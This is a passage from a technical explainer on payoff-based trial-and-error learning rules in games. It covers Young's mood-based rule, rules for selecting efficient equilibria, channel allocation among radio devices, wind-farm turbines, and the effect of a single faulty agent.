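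The agents need two experiments to leave the equilibrium. An agent who tries A once gets 0 and goes back to B. The other agent gets 0.8 for one round, becomes hopeful, and is content again when her payoff returns to 0.2. But if the first agent tries A twice in a row, the other gets 0.8 twice and adopts it as her benchmark. When the first agent then goes back to B, her payoff falls to 0.2, and she becomes watchful and then discontent. The agents also leave if both try A in the same round, since each then gets 0.5.

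Suppose ε is 1% and a discontent agent settles with probability 1/2 whatever its payoff. On average, the agents then stay at the equilibrium for about 3,300 rounds before spending about 150 away from it. Allowing for failed experiments, both play B in about 94% of rounds. With the same ε, the agents in the background section, who could see each other's last action and knew their own payoffs, did so in 98% of rounds. Under Young's rule, the share rises to 99.4% when ε is 0.1%.

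### Why equilibria last longer than anything else

Young proved that for any interdependent game with at least one pure equilibrium and any δ above zero, the agents play a pure equilibrium at least 1 − δ of the time if ε is small enough. The proof uses the rooted trees from the background section to count experiments.

A state is settled if every agent is content and the benchmark actions, played together, yield exactly the benchmark payoffs. From any other state, the agents can reach a settled one in at most three rounds, without experimenting, by continuing to play their benchmark actions. Watchful and hopeful agents always play theirs, content agents do so unless they experiment, and discontent agents may draw theirs by chance and become content with it.

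In a settled state that is not an equilibrium, some agent could gain by changing its action, and a single experiment can find the improvement. If the change hurts nobody else, at least one benchmark payoff rises and none falls. Such improvements can't go on forever because the game has finitely many payoffs, so eventually the agents either reach an equilibrium or an experiment hurts someone, who becomes discontent after two bad rounds.

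Interdependence guarantees that the discontent agents have some joint choice of actions that changes the payoff of an agent outside their group, whom we can call Jo. If the change lowers Jo's payoff, two rounds of the lower payoff make her discontent. If it raises her payoff, two rounds of the higher payoff raise her benchmark, and two rounds of the old actions then make her discontent. Young calls this the "goat effect" in reverse, after the story of a rabbi who told an unhappy peasant to put a goat in his house and later delighted him by letting him remove it.

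Discontent agents pick actions at random, so every sequence of choices has some chance of occurring, and that chance does not shrink as ε goes to zero. Discontent can therefore spread from agent to agent, without further experiments, until everyone is searching. They may then all draw their parts of an equilibrium in the same round and become content.

At an equilibrium, a single experiment cannot raise the agent's payoff, so the agent returns to its old action. Others may have become watchful or hopeful, but one ordinary round makes them content again with their old benchmarks. Benchmarks can change only if another experiment occurs at the same time or before everyone is content again. Taupin and colleagues point out that a rule of this type can identify equilibria because of the two waiting moods. If content agents became discontent after one bad round, a single experiment could break up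 an equilibrium.

We can prove the theorem by applying these counts to the trees. Suppose the tree with the least total resistance were rooted at a non-equilibrium state z. From z, the agents can reach some equilibrium e by a path on which every step has the lowest resistance of any step out of its state, and that resistance is at most 1. We add this path to the tree and remove the old arrows out of the states along it. Each replacement has no more resistance than the arrow it replaces, and the only extra arrow, the one out of z, has a resistance of at most 1.

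The old tree also contained a route from e towards z. The part of this route from e to the first state with different benchmarks had a total resistance of at least 2. We remove the arrows on that part and redirect any intermediate states back to e, which adds no resistance because their benchmarks are still those of e. The result is a tree rooted at e whose total resistance is at least 1 lower than the old tree's. So z cannot be stochastically stable, and only equilibria can be.

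### How slow the search can be

When every agent is discontent, they all have to draw their equilibrium actions and settle on them in the same round. If each agent has two actions and settles with probability 1/2, and the game has a single equilibrium, the chance of this in a given round is 1 in 4^n for n agents. That is about one in a million for 10 agents and one in a trillion for 20. Groups can often do better, because some agents may already be content with the right action.

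If a group depends on such a draw, the experiments must become rarer as the group grows to meet the theorem's "rare enough" condition. An equilibrium lasts on the order of 1/ε² rounds, which must be much longer than the search takes. In the example, ε would have to be well below 1/2^n, which is about one in a million for 20 agents.

Even a cleverer rule would be slow in some games. Talebi cites a proof that no uncoupled rule can reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one within a time that grows only polynomially with the number of players. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that, for some fixed margin of error, even reaching an approximate equilibrium takes every uncoupled rule a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players, even if each player has only two actions. These are worst cases, but slow convergence is not limited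 to unusual games. *Stochastic Learning Dynamics and Speed of Evolution in Population Games*, by Arieli and Young, shows that convergence can take exponentially long even in weakly acyclic games if each player's improvements depend on her own random shocks.

### A player whom nothing can disturb

Young gives a three-player game in which his rule can fail. The following version has the same structure. Player 3 controls a switch and gets a payoff of 1 whatever anyone does. Players 1 and 2 play matching pennies when the switch is up and the Prisoner's Dilemma when it is down. The only pure equilibrium has the switch down and players 1 and 2 both playing B.

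Suppose player 3 starts content with the switch up. When she experiments with the other position, she still gets 1, so she puts the switch back. Nothing the others do can make her watchful, hopeful or discontent. Players 1 and 2 can therefore go on playing matching pennies forever, except during her brief experiments.

The game is not interdependent, because players 1 and 2 together cannot affect player 3's payoff. If player 3 earned a thousandth more whenever the other two made the same choice, the theorem would apply. The rule reacts to any change in payoff, however small, so the other players' discontent would eventually affect her.

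This sensitivity is a drawback when tiny payoff changes mean nothing, so Young also describes a version in which agents ignore changes up to some tolerance. If every subgroup can change some outsider's payoff by more than the tolerance, this version finds approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than the tolerance by deviating.

Interdependence is sufficient for the rule to find an equilibrium, but not always necessary. For example, if two towns have no road in common, their drivers taken together are not interdependent. The drivers in each town still reach an equilibrium if they are interdependent among themselves.

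With only two players, the condition is unnecessary. If the players are not in a cycle of best replies, ordinary experiments lead them to an equilibrium. In a cycle, they take turns improving their own payoffs. Each player returns to her starting payoff after a full cycle, so the other player's moves must have cancelled her gains. Each player can therefore hurt the other, and Young shows that this is enough to make both discontent.

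In the passing game, for example, suppose both players show heads, so the mismatcher is losing. She experiments with tails and wins. The matcher loses twice and becomes discontent. While searching, he happens to show tails twice in a row, so the mismatcher loses twice and becomes discontent too. Both may then draw "pass" in the same round and settle. This sequence takes one experiment, whereas under the simple rule the players needed two in the same round.

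### What no payoff-based rule can do

Changing Young's rule would not fix the problem with the switch. Suppose there are two games in which player 3 always gets 1. The other players have a pure equilibrium only when the switch is up in the first game, and only when it is down in the second. Player 3's own actions and payoffs don't let her tell the games apart, so any payoff-based rule must make her behave the same way in both. If the switch is up at least 90% of the time in the first game, it is up just as often in the second, where the players can then be at equilibrium at most 10% of the time.

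*Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Babichenko, 2012) established what payoff-based rules can and cannot do in general. The table combines Babichenko's results, as Talebi reports them, with Young's for games that have a pure equilibrium. "Generic games" means almost all such games, excluding those with special coincidences such as payoff ties.

| Aim | All games | Generic games |
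|---|---|---|
| Play settles at a pure equilibrium for good | Impossible | Impossible, unless agents have extra information |
| Agents play a pure equilibrium at least 1 − δ of the time | Impossible, except with two players | Possible with Young's rule |

The impossibility of settling for good in generic games is specific to payoff-based rules. When agents can see one another's actions, Hart and Mas-Colell's rule with a two-period memory settles at a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Agents who see only their own payoffs cannot tell whether the others are also playing best replies. Johnston and colleagues note that even among games with many players, no payoff-based rule settles for good in every generic game with a pure equilibrium.

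Young's agents avoid this limit by never ceasing to experiment, so their share of time at equilibrium stays below 100%. Babichenko (2010), in an earlier version of *Completely Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibria*, proved that no single payoff-based rule with finite memory can bring this share to 100% in the long run across almost all games with a pure equilibrium. Agents who experimented less and less often would have to track how much time had passed, which takes unlimited memory.

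The extra information in the table can be very modest. If every agent knows how many agents there are, or each has its own number, some payoff-based rule makes play settle at a pure equilibrium in all generic games. These games have no payoff ties, so any agent's change of action changes everyone else's payoffs, and agents can in principle signal to one another by changing actions. But this information is not enough in the game with the switch. Player 3 may know that there are three players and that she is the third, but she still can't tell which position of the switch the others need.

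Accepting approximate equilibria also changes the answer. Babichenko constructed a payoff-based rule with finite memory under which, after some time, the agents always play an ε-equilibrium. Talebi explains that an approximate equilibrium in mixed strategies can include a small probability of trying every action, so agents can keep searching without leaving it. A pure equilibrium, however, is a single point, and an agent leaves it whenever it tries another action.

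## Radio devices choosing channels: finding the best equilibrium when payoffs are noisy

Young's trial-and-error rule leads agents to a pure equilibrium, but if a game has several, it doesn't reliably favour the better ones. Some equilibria can be much better than others when radio devices share a few channels. Devices on the same channel interfere with each other, and each sees only its own throughput, the amount of data it gets through. In *Learning-Based Channel Access in Wi-Fi* (2025), for example, access points use the performance they observe to choose a channel, its width and a setting that governs how long they wait before transmitting.

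Suppose two devices choose between two channels, and their payoffs are throughputs as a share of the maximum:

| | Device 2 on channel 1 | Device 2 on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Device 1 on channel 1** | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| **Device 1 on channel 2** | 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3 |

Both ways of splitting up are equilibria, but welfare is 1.7 in one and 0.9 in the other. At the poor equilibrium, a device that switches alone shares a channel and earns even less. *Self-Organization in Decentralized Networks* designs the payoffs so that some equilibria solve an optimisation problem for the whole network. The devices then need a rule that finds those equilibria.

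### Settling more readily for a higher payoff

Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, kept the four moods of Young's rule but changed two probabilities. Under Young's rule, a content agent always adopts an experiment that raises its payoff. Under the new rule, it does so with probability ε^G(Δ), where Δ is the gain. A discontent agent that has just earned u settles with probability ε^F(u), regardless of its old benchmark. Pradelski and Young ignore the old benchmark because a discontent agent usually tries many actions before settling, so its earlier payoff becomes less important.

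F and G are decreasing linear functions, so agents accept high payoffs and large gains more readily. With n agents, F must stay between 0 and 1/(2n), and G between 0 and 1/2. For the two devices, we can use F(u) = 0.22 − 0.2u and G(Δ) = 0.45 − 0.4Δ. At ε = 1%, a discontent device accepts a payoff of 0.9 with probability 83% and a payoff of 0.2 with probability 44%.

As under Young's rule, leaving either equilibrium takes two experiments, after which both devices can become discontent without further experiments. But settling into an equilibrium now has a resistance too, because both devices must accept their payoffs. Their resistances add up to F(0.9) + F(0.8) = 0.10 for the good equilibrium and F(0.5) + F(0.4) = 0.26 for the poor one, so the good one is easier to enter.

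The rooted trees give the same result for any number of agents. We start with the least-resistance tree rooted at the state where everyone is discontent. To move its root to an equilibrium, we remove the arrow out of that equilibrium, which has resistance 2, and add an arrow from the discontent state to the equilibrium. The new arrow's resistance is the sum of F over the agents' payoffs, which is smallest at the equilibrium with the highest welfare because F falls linearly with payoffs.

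The limits on F and G ensure that no other profile does better. If a profile is not an equilibrium, one accepted experiment is enough to leave it, so the arrow we remove has a resistance below 1.5. The arrow we add has a resistance between 0 and 0.5, so the total falls by less than 1.5 for a non-equilibrium profile and by more than 1.5 for any equilibrium. Pradelski and Young thus proved that in every interdependent game with a pure equilibrium, only the equilibria with the highest welfare are stochastically stable. In a coordination game with two conventions, their rule selects the payoff-dominant one even if the other is risk-dominant, unlike the models from 1993.

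However, the preference for the best equilibrium can be very weak. In the two-device game, the trees for the two equilibria differ in resistance by only 0.16, so the ratio of time spent at the poor equilibrium to time spent at the good one shrinks like ε^0.16. At ε = 1%, this factor is still about a half. It falls to 1% only when ε is about 3 × 10^(−13). Devices that choose a thousand times a second would then stay at either equilibrium for more than 100 trillion years on average.

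Adding agents weakens the preference further, because F must stay below 1/(2n). If 20 devices have two equilibria that differ only in one device's payoff, the resistances differ by less than 1/40, and at ε = 1% the corresponding factor is at least 0.89. Pradelski and Young left open whether moderate experimentation would quickly lead to a good outcome in some classes of games.

The rule also compares payoffs across agents, so the units matter. If we doubled one device's payoffs, that device would count twice as much. A designer can adjust how agents' payoffs are compared by giving each agent its own function F_i, which need not be linear. The rule then selects the equilibrium where the sum of the F_i is smallest, and no other equilibrium is better for one agent without being worse for another.

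Some later rules protect the worst-off agent instead. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) describes one that selects the equilibrium with the highest minimum payoff, after transforming payoffs in a way that depends on how each agent explores. Without the transformation, it would select an equilibrium where two devices earn 0.5 each over one where they earn 0.9 and 0.3, although the second has higher welfare. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) reports a similar result for approximate equilibria, using the lowest value across players to select among them.

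### When there is no pure equilibrium

If a game has no pure equilibrium, Pradelski and Young's rule trades welfare against stability. They measure instability by S, the largest gain that any agent could make by switching alone. If F has slope −b and G has slope −d, the stochastically stable profiles are those with the highest value of

bW − dS,

where W is welfare. A large S counts against a profile because agents accept large gains more readily, which makes the profile easier to leave. The table shows Pradelski and Young's example with two agents and two actions:

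| Profile | Payoffs | Welfare W | Largest gain from switching S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 30, 30 | 60 | 10 |
| A, B | 0, 40 | 40 | 10 |
| B, A | 24, 23 | 47 | 6 |
| B, B | 10, 20 | 30 | 3 |

If d/b is below 3.25, the agents spend most of their time at (A, A), which has the highest welfare. Between 3.25 and about 5.67, they favour (B, A). Above that, they favour (B, B), where nobody can gain much by switching but welfare is lowest. A designer who wants high welfare should therefore make discontent agents sensitive to their payoffs and content agents less sensitive to gains.

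### Stopping at the maximum payoff

Under the rules so far, even a device with a perfect connection keeps experimenting. If 20 devices each experiment in 1% of rounds, at least one experiments in 18% of rounds. Taupin and colleagues changed the rules for games where payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agents know it. A content agent whose benchmark payoff is 1 now stops experimenting, because no other action could give it more.

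If every agent's benchmark payoff is 1, nobody experiments and play stops changing. Taupin and colleagues proved that in an interdependent game where at least one profile gives every agent a payoff of 1, the agents reach such a profile with probability 1 and stay there. If only some agents earn 1, the others keep searching, which can lower the satisfied agents' payoffs and make those agents discontent again. If no profile gives everyone 1, the rule selects equilibria much as Pradelski and Young's does.

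Babichenko showed that payoff-based agents can't settle permanently in every generic game without extra information. Here the extra information is the highest possible payoff, which lets an agent recognise a best reply without knowing what the others are doing. Engineers could make profiles that give agents this payoff more common by setting a device's payoff to 1 once it has the data rate it needs.

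Taupin and colleagues also relaxed the limits on F and G. F may be as high as F₀/n and G must stay below G₀, where F₀ + G₀ is at most 1. A designer who keeps G small can nearly double the range of F and so strengthen the preference for high welfare, but the range still shrinks as the number of agents grows.

### Blocks and bins for noisy payoffs

Radio signals fade and recover even when no device changes channel, so noise alone can make trial-and-error agents discontent. *Trial and Error Learning for Dynamic Distributed Channel Allocation in Random Medium* proved that the original rule gives unsatisfactory results under these conditions. In the paper's modified rule, devices react only to payoff changes above a threshold, which they estimate as they go. This works if there is a limit to how far noise can move a payoff.

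Taupin and colleagues allow any random payoffs between 0 and 1. Each agent keeps the same action for a block of τ rounds, averages its payoffs and sorts the average into a bin of width δ. A content agent ignores an average that falls in its benchmark bin or a neighbouring one, so it doesn't react when noise pushes an average just over the edge of a bin.

The blocks must be long enough to make false alarms rare. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, the average of τ independent payoffs is too high by δ or more with probability at most exp(−2τδ²), and the same holds for an average that is too low. Taupin and colleagues set

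τ = τ₀ log(1/ε), rounded up, with 2τ₀δ² ≥ 1.

The bound then becomes ε^(2τ₀δ²), which is at most ε, so false alarms have a resistance of at least 1, like experiments. It takes two false alarms in a row to make a content agent discontent or change its benchmark, and together they have a resistance of at least 2, as much as leaving an equilibrium by experiments.

At ε = 1%, blocks need 231 rounds for bins of width 0.1, 922 for width 0.05, and about 23,000 for width 0.01. Blocks can be shorter if the designer knows that payoffs vary little.

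Wide bins also have a drawback. Agents ignore small changes, so every proper subgroup must be able to change some outsider's average payoff by at least 3δ. This holds in any interdependent game if δ is small enough, but a designer who doesn't know the game can't tell how small δ must be.

If the game has a pure equilibrium and F and G are linear, a stable profile either gives every agent an average payoff within δ of 1, or leaves no agent able to gain more than 3δ by switching alone and has welfare close to that of the best equilibrium. Taupin and colleagues state that total welfare falls short by at most 2δ, but their derivation supports only a bound of 2δ per agent. For 20 devices and bins of width 0.05, the per-agent bound allows a total loss of 2 out of a maximum of 20. They concede that bins small enough to identify the best equilibrium exactly would probably require impractically long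 blocks.

Noise also makes it harder to stop experimenting. An agent stops only after a block in which its payoff is exactly 1 in every round, and a later average below 1 − δ can still make it start again. Play is therefore certain to stay at such a profile only if the noise can never produce averages that low.

### Lowering the experimentation rate

With a fixed ε, agents keep leaving the best equilibrium unless everyone earns the maximum. Taupin and colleagues therefore considered lowering ε over time. They used results on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that searches widely at first and gradually reduces its randomness.

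If the experimentation rate ε falls too quickly, the agents may get stuck. In the two-device game, the chance of leaving the poor equilibrium in round k is of order ε_k², where ε_k is the rate in that round. If ε_k = 1/k, these chances have a finite sum, so the devices might never leave. If ε_k = 1/√k, the sum is infinite, and the devices eventually leave however long they have been there. In general, let Γ be the resistance to leaving the deepest trap that doesn't contain a best state. The probability of being in a best state tends to 1 if and only if the sum of ε_k^Γ over all rounds is infinite. The fastest safe schedule is roughly k^(−1/Γ).

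Convergence can still be extremely slow. With the best schedule for a run of known length N, the probability of ending in the wrong state falls as a power of 1/N. To find the exponent, we divide each trap's disadvantage in the tree calculation by the resistance to leaving it, and take the smallest ratio. In the two-device game the exponent is 0.16/2 = 0.08, so reducing the probability tenfold takes about three trillion times as many rounds.

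Taupin and colleagues suggest that lowering ε exponentially may work better in practice, though it loses the guarantee. They proved their results only for payoffs without noise. They think an extension to noisy payoffs may be possible, but the noisy version doesn't meet the conditions of the annealing theorems.

### Simulated radio networks

*Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (2012) simulated such a rule in small networks, with three transmitters sharing four channels and four transmitters sharing five, at ε = 2%. Each transmitter chose a channel and one of 6 to 10 power levels. With five channels and eight power levels, each transmitter has 40 combinations to try, so four transmitters have 2.56 million possible profiles.

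In runs of ten million rounds, the transmitters divided their time much as a simplified theoretical model predicted, even when the runs used a more realistic model of signal fading. Adding channels or power levels slowed convergence because the transmitters had more combinations to explore.

*Distributed Spectrum Access with Spatial Reuse* (2012) tested a different rule, in which users adjust their probabilities of choosing each of five channels and keep each choice for 100 time slots to estimate its average payoff. Performance stayed within 8% of what a central planner could achieve at every transmission range tested. But this was a potential game, where agents don't need discontent to reach an equilibrium. Blocks of 100 rounds would also be short for Taupin and colleagues' guarantee, which would then require bins at least 0.15 wide at ε = 1%.

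### What a single bit adds

Much of the waiting under trial-and-error rules occurs because agents cannot directly tell one another that they are dissatisfied. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let each agent broadcast one bit to signal "content" or "discontent". Their rule works in stochastic games, where payoffs also depend on a state, such as the amount of data waiting in a network, that changes with the agents' actions. Every agent can see the state, and a strategy specifies an action for each state.

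The agents explore in phases. At the start of each phase, every agent draws a strategy at random and follows it for many rounds, occasionally taking a random action. From its own payoffs, it estimates the value U of its strategy and the value of its best reply. If U falls short of the best reply by more than the agent's tolerance, it broadcasts "discontent". Otherwise it broadcasts "content" with probability

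ξ^(C − U),

where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 and C is at least as large as any possible U. This is the simplest case, in which the aim is to maximise the sum of the agents' values.

The agents randomise independently, so their probabilities multiply. If the profile is an equilibrium within their tolerances, they all broadcast "content" with probability ξ raised to the sum of the C's minus welfare. Otherwise, they never all do so. The best equilibrium therefore gets unanimous approval most often. Each agent counts the unanimous phases in which it played each of its strategies, and finally commits to the strategy with the highest count.

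In the two-device game, let C = 1 for each device and ξ = 0.01. If their estimates are accurate, the devices unanimously approve the good equilibrium about once in 16 phases and the poor one about once in 630, a factor of about 40. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, the corresponding factor at ε = 1% was only about two. The preference can be much stronger with the bit because the devices draw new strategies in every phase, so they can't get trapped at the poor equilibrium while they explore.

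The designer can also change the goal. If agents use the logarithm of U in the exponent, they maximise the product of their values, which penalises very unequal outcomes. With unlimited tolerances, they maximise welfare whether or not the result is an equilibrium.

Kiremitci and colleagues bounded the agents' regret, here the total welfare lost over T rounds compared with always playing the best equilibrium. The expected regret is at most

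C₁ + C₂ log T + C₃εT,

where ε is now the probability of a random action within a phase. The logarithmic term is the cost of exploring and of occasionally committing to the wrong strategies. The last term grows in proportion to T, because the strategies that look best while others sometimes act at random may not be best once they stop. Reducing ε makes this loss smaller, but the agents then need longer phases to estimate their best replies.

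The guarantee requires a single best equilibrium, sufficiently accurate estimates and a small enough ξ. Agents count their own strategies separately, so if ξ were too large, a strategy that belongs to many mediocre equilibria could receive more approvals than one that belongs only to the best equilibrium.

Even with the bit, the agents still have to search through all the profiles. Kiremitci and colleagues simulated three agents with three actions and three states, which gives each agent 27 strategies and the group 19,683 profiles. Welfare came close to the optimum, but the agents explored for a million phases of 200 or 250 rounds each, enough to draw every profile about 50 times. Ten such agents would have about 200 trillion profiles. The regret bound grows logarithmically with time, but its constants grow rapidly with the number of profiles, and so exponentially with the number of agents.

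## Turbines in a wind farm: maximising total output, and what one deviating turbine can do

Pradelski and Young's rule is meant to find the best equilibrium, but the profile with the highest welfare need not be an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, welfare is highest when both agents play A, which is not an equilibrium. A wind farm has the same problem, because its operator wants the highest total output, whichever turbines produce it, but a turbine that maximises its own output can lower the total.

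### How turbines get in each other's way

A turbine takes energy out of the wind and leaves a wake of slower air, so any turbine in the wake produces less power. Howland, Bas Quesada and colleagues (2022) note that operators nevertheless run each turbine to maximise only its own power. Annoni, Seiler and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Wake Models for Wind Farm Control* that coordinating the turbines properly could raise the farm's total output.

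In a textbook model, a turbine's setting a, the axial induction factor, is the fraction by which it slows the wind at its rotor. If the wind arrives at speed V, the turbine's power is proportional to V³ × 4a(1 − a)², and the air behind it moves at V(1 − 2a). The turbine's own output is highest at a = 1/3, but the air behind it then moves at a third of its original speed. Since power is proportional to the cube of wind speed, a second turbine directly behind the first produces at most 1/27 as much.

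The table gives each turbine's output as a share of the power in the undisturbed wind. The rear turbine always uses its own best setting.

| Front turbine's setting | Front turbine | Rear turbine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 59.3% | 2.2% | 61.5% |
| 1/5 | 51.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |

In this model, total output is highest when the front turbine's setting is lowered from 1/3 to 1/5. This cuts the front turbine's output by 14% but raises the farm's total by 4%. It is not an equilibrium, because the front turbine could raise its own output by going back to 1/3. Real wakes mix with the surrounding air and recover some of their speed, so the actual numbers depend on turbine spacing and the weather.

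Operators can also turn the turbines slightly out of the wind to push their wakes aside. In *Coordinated Learning for Wind Farm Optimization*, Riehl, Moens and Chatelain tested learning algorithms that control both the turbines' angles and their induction factors to maximise the farm's power, starting with a simplified model of the wakes. Howland and colleagues steered the wakes of a real array, using a model of the air flow to choose the settings.

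Marden and colleagues wanted a method that works without such a model, because engineers understand the interactions between turbines poorly. Without knowing how the wakes behave, nobody can work out how much output a turbine takes from the rest of the farm, which rules out the charges that made drivers take account of one another. Marden and colleagues also assumed that each turbine can learn only from its own setting and output, without knowing the others' settings.

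### A rule with two moods

Their rule keeps the benchmark action and benchmark payoff from Young's rule but uses only two of its moods, content and discontent. Payoffs must be at least 0 and below 1.

A content agent plays its benchmark action with probability 1 − ε^c and otherwise experiments with one of its other actions. The constant c is at least N, the number of agents. A discontent agent picks each of its actions with equal probability.

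The agent then looks at its payoff u. If it was content, and both its action and its payoff match its benchmarks, nothing changes. In every other case, the new action and payoff become its benchmarks, and it is content with probability

ε^(1−u)

and discontent otherwise.

Under this rule, a bad experiment never makes an agent return to its old action. The agent also doesn't check whether a new payoff is better than the old one, so at ε = 1%, a content agent whose payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8 still becomes discontent 60% of the time.

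This is how the rule avoids favouring equilibria. Under Young's rule, equilibria last longer than other profiles because agents wait before reacting to a change and return to their old action after a failed experiment. Without these two features, a single experiment can upset any settled profile, whether or not it is an equilibrium, and in an interdependent game the discontent can then spread to everyone. Leaving any settled profile therefore has resistance c, and profiles differ only in how easily the agents enter them.

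To enter a profile, every agent must accept its payoff there. The resistances add up to

Σ_i (1 − u_i) = N − W,

where W is the profile's welfare, so the profile with the highest welfare is the easiest to enter.

Suppose there are K settled profiles. The best tree rooted at one of them has an arrow from each of the others to the state where everyone is discontent, and one arrow from there to the root. Its total resistance is c(K − 1) + N − W. The best tree rooted at the discontent state has one arrow from each settled profile, so its total is cK. Since c is at least N, cK is higher than the total for any profile with positive welfare. Marden and colleagues thus proved that in every interdependent game, the stochastically stable profiles are exactly those with the highest welfare.

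In the Prisoner's Dilemma with c = 2, there are four settled profiles, and the totals are as follows.

| State | Welfare | Resistance to entering | Total resistance of the best tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| One plays A, the other B (each way) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Both play B | 0.4 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| Both discontent | – | – | 8.0 |

Only the profile where both play A is stochastically stable, although either agent could gain 0.3 by switching. An agent that switches usually can't keep the gain, because its partner's payoff drops from 0.5 to 0. At ε = 1%, the partner accepts this drop only 1% of the time. Otherwise the partner starts choosing at random, and soon both agents are searching again.

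### Accuracy costs time

The first two totals differ by only 0.2. At ε = 1%, this makes the better profile only about 2.5 times as common as each mixed one, ignoring constant factors. The calculated long-run shares for this ε are about 51% of rounds with both agents playing A, 42% with the agents choosing differently, and 7% with both playing B. This is better than choosing at random, which would give 25%, 50% and 25%, but far from settling on A.

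For both to play A 95% of the time, ε would have to be about 10^(−8). Each agent would then experiment about once in 10^16 rounds. If the agents began at a poor profile, they would probably still be there after 10^15 rounds.

Experiments become even rarer with more agents. With ten agents, c = 10 and ε = 0.1, a content agent experiments once in ten billion rounds. In a row of ten turbines 800 metres apart, a wind of 8 metres per second takes 15 minutes to carry a change from the first turbine to the last. If each round lasts 15 minutes, the whole row makes about one experiment every 28,500 years. Yet ε = 0.1 is too large for an accurate result, because a welfare advantage of 0.2 now gives a factor of only 1.6.

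The trade-off is clearer if we fix how often agents experiment. Let η = ε^c be the probability that a content agent experiments. Agents then spend about η^(g/c) times as much time in a profile as in one whose welfare is higher by g. With ten agents and η = 1%, a welfare advantage of 0.2 makes a profile only about 10% more common. Pradelski and Young's rule also favours high welfare less strongly as agents are added. For a given ε, the two-mood rule continues to favour high welfare strongly, but agents experiment less often.

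The condition that c be at least N is stricter than necessary. For the best profile to have a lower tree total than the discontent state, c only has to exceed N minus the highest welfare. If ten turbines each earn 0.9 at the best profile, any c above 1 will do. But a designer gains nothing by squeezing all payoffs into the range from 0.9 to 1, because the differences in welfare would also shrink tenfold, exactly cancelling the benefit of lowering c from 10 to 1.

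A large farm also has many profiles that are nearly as good as the best. Ten turbines with five settings each have almost ten million profiles. Even if the farm spends far more time in the best profile than in any other single profile, it may still spend most of its time in the others combined unless ε is very small.

The basic theorem assumes that the wind stays the same. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the result to games with random disturbances that are independent from round to round and take finitely many values. This does not cover a lasting change in wind direction, which changes which turbines stand in the wakes of others and so may change the best profile before the turbines have found it.

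### The turbine at the front

*A Model-Free Approach to Wind Farm Control Using Game Theoretic Methods* (Marden, Ruben and Pao, 2013) applied this line of work to wind farms and showed that a learning rule can provably maximise energy production without a model of the aerodynamics. For the two-mood rule, such a guarantee depends on which payoffs the turbines use.

If each turbine sees only its own output, the textbook model of two turbines is not interdependent. The front turbine affects the rear one, but the rear turbine, however discontent it becomes, can't change the wind that reaches the front one, and so can't change the front one's output. The front turbine therefore learns as if it were alone and settles on a = 1/3, and the farm gets 61.5% instead of 64%.

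A real turbine also slightly slows the air in front of it, so the rear turbine does have some influence, but ordinary gusts would hide it.

The operator can avoid the problem by measuring the farm's total output and sending that number to every turbine as its payoff. The front turbine's payoff then rises when it changes from 1/3 to 1/5. All the turbines have the same payoff, so the best profile is also an equilibrium. But the turbines are no longer learning only from their own output, and the farm needs a way to send them the total.

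### A turbine that is stuck or erratic

So far, every agent has followed the rule. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies what happens when one agent doesn't, starting with two simple faults.

Suppose one agent chooses at random in every round. In an interdependent game, its choices keep changing another agent's payoff, which makes that agent discontent. The discontent spreads as before, but it never ends, because no profile lasts long enough for the others to remain content. As ε goes to zero, all the other agents are discontent almost all the time and play every profile equally often. A single turbine that chooses at random can therefore make a farm of any size behave as if every turbine were choosing at random.

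If one agent always plays the same action, the others can still settle, but perhaps not on the best profile. Suppose the first agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma always plays A, which is its part of the best profile. The second agent then gets 0.5 from playing A and 0.8 from playing B, and nothing it does can make the first agent react, so it learns to play B. The first agent gets 0, and welfare falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

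The second agent at least does well for itself here. Shah and Marden's next example shows that the agents who follow the rule may not even reach the outcome that is best for them as a group. Three agents each choose A or B, and each cell lists their payoffs in order.

| | Third plays A, second plays A | Third plays A, second plays B | Third plays B, second plays A | Third plays B, second plays B |
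|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays A** | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 |
| **First plays B** | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |

Welfare is highest, at 1.0, when the first agent plays A and the other two play B. If all three follow the rule, this is the only stochastically stable profile.

Now suppose the third agent always plays B. The first agent then gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever the second agent does. While the third agent was still learning, it sometimes played A, and the second agent could then affect the first agent's payoff. The third agent no longer plays A, so the interdependence that the rule relies on is gone. The first agent settles on B, and the second agent's best remaining payoff is 0.1. The two learners earn 0.2 between them, although they could have had 0.9.

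### Why no payoff-based rule can cope with every fault

Shah and Marden proved that no payoff-based rule works in every interdependent game when one agent is faulty. For example, if one agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma plays at random, it plays B half the time, so no rule for the other agent can keep them both at A.

For an agent that is stuck on one action, the proof compares the three-agent game above with a second game. The only difference is that when the first agent plays A and the others play B, the payoffs in the second game are 0, 0 and 0.1 instead of 0, 0.9 and 0.1. As a result, the best profiles with the third agent playing B now all have the first agent playing B.

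With the third agent stuck on B, the first agent earns 0 from A and 0.1 from B in both games. It cannot tell the games apart from its own payoffs, so it must behave the same way in both. But a rule that worked in both games would have to make it play A in the original game and B in the new one.

The same proof also rules out the weaker aim of having the agents who still follow the rule maximise their own total, given what the stuck agent does. It doesn't show that a stuck turbine always reduces a farm's output by much. In some games, the remaining agents can still affect one another and may find the best profile available to them.

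### An agent that is harder to please

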